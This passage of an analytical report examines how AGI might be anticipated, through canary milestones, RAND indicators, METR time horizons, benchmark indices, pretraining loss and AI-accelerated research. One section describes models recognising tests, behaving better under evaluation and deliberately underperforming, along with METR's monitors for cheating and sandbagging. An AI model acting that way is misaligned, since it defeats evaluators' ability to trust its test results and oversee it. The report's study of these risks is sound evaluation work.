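Cremer and Whittlestone drew this map without a panel and call it "far from definitive". Later progress has exposed two problems. First, some canaries are harder to detect than the abilities that depend on them. The map places grammar and mathematical reasoning after the ability to attach symbols to representations. Anyone can check whether a language model writes grammatically, but finding out how the model represents a sentence internally takes difficult research, so an observer would probably have noticed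 the grammar first.

Second, the dependencies the arrows show may be wrong. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. A few months later, in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract pattern puzzles designed to resist memorisation. If that model also could not store new long-term memories, at least some reasoning by analogy does not depend on that ability.

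Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that later milestones might follow a canary too quickly for anyone to prepare, so they suggest adding timing estimates to the maps. They also acknowledge that a good map might show AI developers what to work on next. Cremer and Whittlestone still prefer too many canaries to too few, because monitoring a useless one usually does less harm than missing an important one. That is reasonable for deciding what to monitor, but an institution that took disruptive action whenever any canary milestone was reached would respond to many false alarms.

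### Why famous achievements raised no alarm

Machines have passed many milestones that people once associated with human intelligence. They have won at chess and Go, passed professional examinations, and earned a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but none of these achievements led people to agree that it was time to raise an alarm.

Narrow programs turned out to be enough to master chess and Go. Etzioni argued that most of the intelligence in game-playing programs came from the people who framed the problem and designed the solution. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself world-class Go in a few hours in 2017, but by 2020 its abilities were hardly any broader.

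Examinations and the Olympiad are harder to dismiss this way, because one language model can answer questions in law, medicine and mathematics. Critics instead question what a high score means. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the view of François Chollet, who designed the original ARC test, that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can give a system through enough training data without making it able to reason generally. A person who passes a bar exam probably has many abilities that the exam doesn't test, since nobody can memorise millions of worked answers, but the same inference is much less safe for a machine.

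Standards have also shifted. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the field responded to chess, Go and chatbots by redrawing the boundary between machines and humans to keep them apart. This can be an evasion or a sensible response to evidence. When a program with no other abilities wins at chess, people learn that chess requires less general intelligence than they had thought. It is hard to tell which has happened unless somebody wrote down beforehand what a win would mean.

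Forecasters had published probabilities of a gold medal at the Olympiad, but governments had not agreed on what they would conclude from one. Sarma and colleagues observe that no single achievement of this kind produced a dramatic change in policy.

Supporters of Cremer and Whittlestone's approach can reply that success on a set of linked milestones would be harder to dismiss. Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of passing any one test with a narrow trick. The chance of passing five tests with five unrelated tricks is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. In practice the chance would be higher, since a developer who knows the list can train for all five. The links between milestones provide a further check. If a system passed a memory test by a trick, the abilities that depend on memory should not improve much. If they did improve, the memory result would be more credible. This check depends on the accuracy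 of the map that links the milestones, and some of the map's arrows already look doubtful.

The most concrete set of milestones so far comes from a bet between Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. The tasks are not linked as on Cremer and Whittlestone's map, but they are too varied for one narrow trick to be enough. The bet also has a deadline, a pass mark and referees, which Etzioni's list lacks. However, it commits nobody except Marcus and Brundage, and the only action it requires is a donation.

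### RAND's five indicators

Sarma and colleagues' RAND report lists five areas to monitor continuously, rather than milestones that a system either passes or fails. Most of the areas are tied to a dispute about how AI will develop.

| Area | What to monitor | What movement would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that resist memorisation | Whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning or have fundamental limits |
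| Research automation | The share of AI research tasks that AI does, and its contribution to new research directions | Whether AI could speed up its own development |
| Economic utility | Productivity, and how far businesses use AI beyond trials | How long economic change lags behind ability |
| Computing investment | The cost of training runs, and whether models keep improving as it rises | Whether larger systems bring diminishing returns |
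| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | Whether models can carry out dangerous operations as well as describe them |

These areas would give warning at different times. Economic utility would probably give the latest warning, since businesses have to adopt a system before it can affect productivity. Investment can rise years before AGI, but spending alone shows only that developers expect a return, so RAND also asks whether the models keep improving. Sensitive capabilities matter even if AGI is far away.

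The indicators have an advantage over canaries because people can measure most of them now, without first agreeing on a map of how intelligence works. Their weakness is that a score can change greatly without settling the dispute over what it shows. This has already happened with fluid intelligence, where the indicator has moved about as far as it can and people still disagree about its meaning. In early 2026 RAND's table put the leading models well below experts on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, although another chapter of the same report gave Gemini's score on ARC-AGI-2 as 85%. By September, Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Sarma and colleagues had already said that high scores on ARC-AGI-2 might reflect better abstract reasoning or just better ways of handling that test.

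Sarma and colleagues do not want any indicator to trigger a response automatically, but they give two examples of results that should lead planners to revise the assumptions behind forecasts that AGI will arrive late. The first is AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and the second is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. These examples are more useful than the table alone because each pairs a level of capability with a belief that should change when AI reaches it.

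### Whether AGI has already arrived

Naming the signs of AGI in advance assumes that people will recognise AGI itself. In early 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, which argued that AGI was already here. Chen and his co-authors point out that we say individual people have general intelligence even though nobody has mastered every subject and everyone makes mistakes. They think we should apply the same standard to machines.

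Johnson explains that they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the expert tier requires abilities such as Olympiad gold and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judge that leading language models meet the first two, and that the third can't be a requirement because hardly any human meets it. They respond similarly to the objections that models invent facts and lack bodies, noting that people have false memories and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

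Quattrociocchi and colleagues published a reply in *Nature* and a longer version online. They accuse Chen and his co-authors of changing the meaning of AGI, which originally required a system to pursue goals reliably across many unfamiliar environments. They also argue that similar answers can come from very different processes. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. But when there was little evidence, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models stayed confident. Such a model could match people on a test and still fail badly in a situation that required caution.

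Other parts of the reply now look weaker. It played down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques, sometimes on problems that had stayed open because few people had worked on them. But mathematicians had not neglected the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem for which OpenAI published an AI's proof in September. AGI Society reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof and Astra then formalised and verified it. The reply also cites an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but this is a forecast that depends on how businesses use AI as well as on what AI can do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the same comment, concludes that current AI has general intelligence in one sense but not in another.

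The dispute became more public with the release of Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Both companies gain commercially from such claims, and AGI Society points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Brockman had praised Astra for passing ARC Prize's test, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh predicted that people would discover trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

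Researchers who have worked on AGI for decades are also divided. Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because they were general, even though they were not yet very capable. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, thinks Astra only does faster what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark. The two could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, so better measurements alone would not resolve their disagreement.

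This makes it impossible to score a warning of "AGI", even in hindsight. An alarm in 2022 would have been timely if Agüera y Arcas is right, but Walsh would say that AGI has still not arrived. Contracts have the same problem. AGI was once a trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the Astra briefing in which Brockman said it no longer was and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

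Institutions can still ask for warning of something more specific than AGI. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) considers Astra only "proto-AGI" but argues that schools can't wait for an agreed definition of AGI, because a system can make their assumptions obsolete without meeting one. A school could ask when AI will be able to complete its coursework undetected, and a health ministry could ask when AI will be able to help a novice make a pathogen. An institution could even ask for warning of AGI if it listed the jobs a system must do, set a pass mark and appointed judges, much as Marcus and Brundage did for their ten tasks.

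## Trends in measured ability and the limits of measurement

A list of jobs with a pass mark can show that AI has reached a level only after it has happened. To get earlier warning, researchers track quantities that change gradually and extrapolate the trends. The three main ones are the length of the tasks AI can complete, a combined score from many benchmarks, and how well a model predicts text. All three improved quickly in 2026, but they did not speed up at the same time, and the first two have become harder to measure as AI has improved.

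### How METR measures a time horizon

METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The original test had 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and a program grades the results.

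For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k),

where P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

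METR also reads a much shorter 80% horizon from the same curve. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Those two values make k about 0.53. The curve then predicts that the model would complete 89% of 15-minute tasks and 21% of tasks that take a person 167 hours, about a working month. It also predicts a 99% horizon of about eight seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

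The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time for which an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

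The people whose work METR times also start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do what an employee who knows the job does in a day.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its 50% horizon at no less than 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The horizon would have to double about 3.4 times (log₂(167 ÷ 16)) to grow from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours.

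How long that takes depends on the doubling time, and estimates from METR's data vary. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with more tasks, found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR corrected an error in its analysis that March, and by November its estimate was about 3.6 months. The table uses the November estimate and the original seven months.

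| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 15 months, mid-2027 | 30 months, September 2028 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 12 months, March 2027 | 24 months, March 2028 |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 6 months, September 2026 | 11 months, February 2027 |

The dates in the table span two years, and uncertainty about the starting point matters about as much as uncertainty about the pace. A later measurement narrows the range. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week. A horizon of 16 hours in March would have grown to 51 hours by September at the fast pace and 29 at the slow pace, and Astra's falls between them. A horizon of 55 hours in March would have grown to 100 hours even at the slow pace, which now looks too high. Growing from 40 hours in September, the horizon would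 reach a working month in about seven months at the fast pace and 14 at the slow one, between spring and late 2027.

One of the RAND report's conditions for revising late forecasts of AGI is that AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. A month-long horizon would seem to meet this condition, but the condition doesn't state a success rate. If the 80% horizon stays as far behind the 50% horizon as it was for Opus 4.6, reaching a month at 80% would take another 14 months at the fast pace, or 27 at the slow one. A company that wants to replace its programmers probably needs the higher rate, though an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need it.

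*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reworks the data to allow for errors in the times recorded for humans to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that makes all horizons too long by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at the fast pace moves the date of any given horizon by about four months. The growth rate could also be affected if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

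Equal proportional increases in human time may also not be equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a time horizon of under four minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so some of the rapid growth between them may come from this easier range, which today's models are well past.

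Nobody knows whether the growth will stay exponential. Todd reports that many people expect it to speed up, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over weeks should be able to do so over months. A reader objected that a junior developer who can build a feature in several weeks can't necessarily guide a large project for years. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent pace to developers rapidly increasing the computation they use for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which they reward a model for good results. That increase has to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total computation.

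### METR's November 2026 update

METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that require judgement and have no answer a program can check.

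The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as Astra have a time horizon of one working week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

Models did worse on judgement. In one task, METR asked them to design AI tests for its own research, and its staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There was some progress in designing tests. Faisal writes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier METR placed every model clearly below it.

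Reinforcement learning is a likely reason for the gap. Developers can reward a model automatically when its code runs or its proof is correct, but rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder because the results may take years to appear. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises claims about AI, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

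These results are less precise than the headline time horizon suggests. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, and the set has too few judgement tasks for METR to say how quickly models are improving on them. This is a serious gap for a warning of AGI, because if judgement is what holds AI back from most intellectual work, the best-measured trend covers abilities that are no longer the obstacle.

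Evidence from inside AI companies also suggests that the tests overstate the models' abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. It estimates that the time horizon on real work, at an 80% success rate, was about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

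The comparison is rough. Naam derived those longer horizons from scores on a benchmark index, and METR did not measure them. An employee who knows a project can do in 16 minutes what would take a newcomer much longer, and some tasks that employees give AI may be impossible for anyone. But METR's earlier research points the same way, since agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

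If real work lagged behind the tests by a constant factor of 33, it would be about five doublings behind, or 18 months at the fast pace. Naam thinks the lag is worse than that, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but a longer such series would be more useful to a labour ministry than another doubling on METR's chart.

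### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, produced by the AI-progress research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses a statistical model that estimates each AI's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Two AIs that share no benchmarks can still be roughly compared through other AIs that share benchmarks with both. A simple average of scores would not work, because older AIs were not tested on the newer benchmarks and newer AIs get nearly full marks on the older ones.

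Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous record of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. A week later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate a five-point gain takes about four months, but this one took roughly two. A single early gain like this could be due to the timing of model releases.

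The points on this scale have no natural meaning, because their size comes from the statistical model. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not represent the same gain in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A straight line on the index therefore doesn't show that AI is improving at a steady rate in any other sense.

A planner also has to choose which earlier models to compare a new one with. When Mythos Preview came out in the spring, Anthropic's version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months, while outside estimates on Epoch's scale put the model on trend. A reader pointed out that the outside estimates were Anthropic's figures converted to Epoch's scale, correcting Todd's initial guess that the two indices might contain different tests. The conversion let people compare Mythos with models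 from OpenAI and Google as well as with Anthropic's earlier ones. Anthropic had been behind on the index, so Mythos may have been a large advance for the company without exceeding the field's usual rate of progress.

The index and the time horizon both show faster progress since 2024, but both favour tasks with checkable answers, so their agreement is little evidence about progress on tasks that are harder to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up on several measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch cautions that the measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. *General capability and capabilities generally* suggests that the agreement could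 come from a shared flaw, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a measure that does not use tasks. Developers first pretrain a model, which means training it to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. A model with a perplexity of four is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

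*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, presents the company's record. He thinks the later stages of training mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict, and he wants developers to adopt loss as a common measure. Loss also stays useful longer than a benchmark because models don't reach a perfect score on it.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), by analysts at METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's results for the models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

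The break in the trend may reflect OpenAI catching up after a delay. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in about March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. If so, the curve should flatten. If AI is instead improving the research itself, as METR thinks it may be at Anthropic, the curve could stay steep. Both explanations predict the same curve for 2026, so the models of 2027 will be better evidence of which is right.

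Some people doubt the shape of the curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces, which affects the loss. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the break in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, because OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

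Even a perfect measurement of pretraining loss would miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that difference is more than a year and a half of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. An agency that watched only OpenAI's loss would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped, but in that period METR's time-horizon estimates rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 to over three and a half hours for GPT-5.

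Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on AI development on it, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. A developer held to a limit on loss would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover.

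In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, as loss broke from its trend while the capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December, offered only as a hypothesis. In this account, models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work on a problem, so a newer model could predict text much better without an equal gain on tasks where it can reason at length.

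### Whether smooth trends rule out surprise

A broad measure can rise smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. It defined an ability as emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If dangerous abilities appear this way, a test for them gives no warning until a model already has them.

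*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring rule creates many of the sudden jumps in measured ability. Suppose an answer has ten parts, the model gets each part right with probability p, and only a fully correct answer scores. If the errors are independent, the expected score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 70%, the score rises only from 0.1% to 3%, and the model seems to have learned almost nothing. An equal rise in p, from 70% to 90%, takes the score to 35%. In the paper's tests, giving GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic made the sudden improvement gradual.

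The reply is good news for anyone designing a warning system, because it suggests that partial credit can reveal progress before a model completes a whole task. The jump still matters, though, because many uses of AI succeed only if the whole task is completed. An intruder who gets through nine of ten security barriers, for example, has still not got in. All-or-nothing scoring may therefore match how success works in practice, even though it hides the approach of an ability on a test.

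Predicting scores from smaller models is also less reliable than the reply might suggest. The usual method is to estimate a large model's loss from small ones, then estimate its score on a task from that loss. Kaplan confirms that developers can forecast the strength of a pretrained model from its loss, but the second step is difficult. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published data and found that scores followed a simple predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. When OpenAI published its loss record, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

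Outside estimates put Mythos Preview about where Epoch's trend predicted the next model would be, yet its ability to hack into computer systems was so dramatic that people asked whether progress had accelerated. The trend roughly predicted when a model of that general strength would arrive, but not what it would be able to break into.

People can also be surprised by a trend they know well. Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she judged that her software engineering forecasts were already much too conservative. Opus 4.6, released in between, was only slightly above the trend line on METR's chart and well within the margin of error. When ability doubles every few months, a forecast that slightly underestimates the pace is wrong almost immediately.

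### Tests that run out

A test can only track progress while models fail part of it. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years of release, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. Recent tests have become saturated sooner. In January 2026, METR increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, already described the new set as nearly saturated. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

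Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments, went from too low to provide much information to too high in about eight months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and leading models scored under 1%. In November, according to Mowshowitz's posts on the new models, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% with the standard set-up. Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. An agency that reviewed the test once a year could have seen a score near zero at one review and a perfect score at the next.

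Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. Both of Astra's runs used the same model, and the software added almost 30 percentage points. METR saw smaller effects when it moved its tests to different software. Its estimate rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell from 94 to 78 minutes for OpenAI's o3, though differences of that size could be partly due to chance.

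A low score is a lower limit on what a model can do. Someone may later find a better prompt or connect the model to better tools, and an ability that testers missed can then appear in a model that millions of people already use. A warning system that checks models only when they are released would not detect it. Testers can reduce this risk by trying hard to draw out a model's abilities before they report a result, but they have to stop at some point, and users keep trying for as long as the model is available.

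Contamination causes the opposite error, a score that is too high. If a test's questions or answers are in a model's training data, the model may reproduce memorized solutions to problems it could not otherwise solve. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of this across widely used tests. They recommend questions that change every month or that a program generates at test time, and private test sets with strict access controls. Private sets, however, make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

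Long tasks pose a more basic obstacle, because someone has to measure how long people take to complete them. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in its January set, and estimated the rest. Having three people complete each of 30 tasks that take a working month would require 15,000 hours of skilled work, or about seven and a half years of one person's time. Hiring more people would shorten the wait, but not to less than a month. Tasks that take a year would delay the first results by at least a year, and at the fast pace the horizon would double more than three times in the meantime.

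*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* also suggests other measures of difficulty, such as the total cost for people and AI to complete a task together. A company could record that cost during ordinary work, without paying anyone to do the task unaided. But cost also falls when computing gets cheaper, so a trend in cost would reflect both progress in ability and changes in price.

### Models that recognise a test

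All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, undermines this assumption. According to METR, models can usually tell that they are being tested, and they behave better in tests than elsewhere.

The problem is greatest for tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it will deceive its user when deception would help it finish a task. If the model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Recognising a test doesn't give a model abilities it lacks, so a high score on a test of ability is still evidence that the model can do the task, provided that it didn't cheat or remember the answer. A low score is harder to interpret because, as METR warns, capable models may also hold back on other tests.

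METR checks for this with automated monitors that look for cheating and deliberate underperformance. It is considering simulations so realistic that a model would mistake them for ordinary use, though it doesn't know whether they are feasible. It is also considering ways to detect from a model's written reasoning or internal activity that the model is thinking about being tested. These checks matter most for thresholds that companies set in advance, because a company that uses a low score to conclude that its model is below a threshold has to show that the model didn't deliberately underperform.

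## AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasters who extrapolate a date from test scores assume that research will continue at its usual pace. If AI takes over part of the research, progress can speed up and shorten the lead time planners expected. In the earlier example, noticing and checking the first clear sign took 15 of the 26 weeks before AGI. If AI doubled the pace of research on the day the sign appeared, AGI would arrive after 13 weeks, before the evaluators had finished their check.

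Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability. It is mainly useful to planners for judging how far to trust the lead times they get from other indicators. It may also change early, because AI researchers work mostly on computers and AI companies can use their newest models before anyone else. The companies are deliberately pursuing this acceleration. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

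AI research can be divided into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing an experiment is largely programming, which AI does well. There is less evidence about how well AI chooses ideas, though in one early experiment it sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two ideas would score higher on benchmarks.

### Three views of takeoff

Takeoff is the growth of AI ability from roughly human level to far beyond it. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which then do the same. Yudkowsky, who expects a rapid takeoff, defines such an explosion as a process in which thinking spent on improving a mind produces a mind that gets more out of the next round. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict automated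 research would compress many years of progress into months. AI companies call the process recursive self-improvement, and Kaplan writes that developers must not let it happen without human oversight.

People who expect a gradual takeoff usually accept that this feedback exists, but they expect AI to speed up research and the wider economy long before it can do everything, so people would see the acceleration coming. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano stated this view as a prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this takeoff would be very fast, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate.

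Others expect bottlenecks to hold AI back. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, count François Chollet among the critics who think diminishing returns or fundamental constraints would prevent an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues mention the difficulty of fitting AI into real organisations and limited computing power. Even a company with a million AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas.

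A labour ministry could wait for economic signs if the gradual view is right, but under the rapid view the clearest sign may appear inside a company's research department before the economy changes much.

### The feedback condition

Whether research by AI would keep accelerating depends partly on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Software efficiency is the amount of AI ability that a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power, and r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling cumulative effort makes software 2.8 times as efficient if r is 1.5, but only 1.6 times as efficient if r is 0.7.

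Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that the effort it puts in each month grows in proportion to efficiency. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI now supplies twice as much effort each month. The speed of progress therefore changes at each doubling by a factor of

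2 ÷ 2^(1/r) = 2^(1 − 1/r).

This is about 1.26 for r = 1.5 and about 0.74 for r = 0.7. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Change in speed at each doubling | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.74 times | 20 months | 59 months |
| 1 | None | 6 months | 30 months |
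| 1.5 | 1.26 times | 2.4 months | 20 months |

With r fixed at 1.5, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 29 months. That can't happen, so at some point r would have to fall or some other limit would have to slow progress.

Estimates of r are too uncertain to settle which case applies. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the median, progress would speed up by 12% with each doubling. It would slow by 65% at the bottom of the range and speed up by 65% at the top.

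An r below 1 would not rule out a sudden arrival. If AI multiplied research effort by ten when it took over the research, progress would at first be ten times as fast. With r at 0.7, efficiency would double almost eight times before progress slowed to its old pace. If a doubling used to take six months, eight doublings would take about 17 months instead of four years. Planners therefore need to know both the size of the initial boost and whether it would grow.

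### Work that AI can't speed up

The calculation above assumes that AI speeds up every part of research. If AI does half of the work eight times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole becomes only

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8

times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the whole would be only twice as fast. If AI instead did 90% of the work eight times as fast, the whole would be 4.7 times as fast. Extending AI to more of the work can therefore help more than making it faster at what it already does.

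This formula treats the two kinds of work as fixed requirements, but researchers who are short of computing power can partly make up for it by choosing their experiments more carefully. A common economic model allows for this by making research output proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Doubling AI labour alone then raises output by only 41%, and the factor in the feedback condition becomes 2^(1/2 − 1/r). Progress speeds up only if r is above 2. With r at 1.5, it slows by 11% at each doubling instead of speeding up by 26%. Limited computing power would be less of an obstacle if more efficient software also reduced the computing power each experiment needs, because the same chips could then run more experiments.

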